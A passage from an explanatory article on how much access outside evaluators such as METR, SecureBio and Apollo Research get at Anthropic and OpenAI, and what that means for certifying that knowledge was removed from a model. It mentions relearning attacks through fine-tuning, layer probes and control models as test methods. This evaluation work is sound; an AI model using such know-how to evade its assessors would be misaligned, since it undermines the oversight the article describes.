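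Anthropic's terms, announced on 15 October, are broader. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

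The limit on sharing architectural details would hinder some of the tests. An assessor can run a relearning attack through a fine-tuning service, but needs to know something about the model's design to choose layers for a probe or build reference models of the same size. Anthropic does try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

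SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has expertise more relevant to a biology certificate than METR's, but much less access. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding this access. Certifying that biological knowledge has been removed would probably require both METR's level of access and SecureBio's expertise.

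OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. That access would be enough for most of the package, but none of the agreements' announced scopes includes testing whether a model has lost knowledge. Goodfire's work is the closest to probing, because its researchers will analyse models' internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

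The terms for Apollo could affect training records in particular. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentioned that a student had started from an older model's weights. To check and publish that claim without OpenAI's confirmation, the assessor would need the random seed and a digital fingerprint of the starting weights.

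Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher calls the assessors' access very narrow. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. A developer may have good reasons to withhold weights or records, but the assessor should still record that evidence from the affected test is missing.

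Time is another constraint. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is to last four months. An assessor could run many relearning attacks in either period but would probably not have time to wait for the developer to distil a new control from a very large model. So the developer would have to train the controls beforehand and keep them, along with the original model.

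A public authority could eventually demand what private assessors now have to negotiate. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, including some about independent external evaluations. The office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
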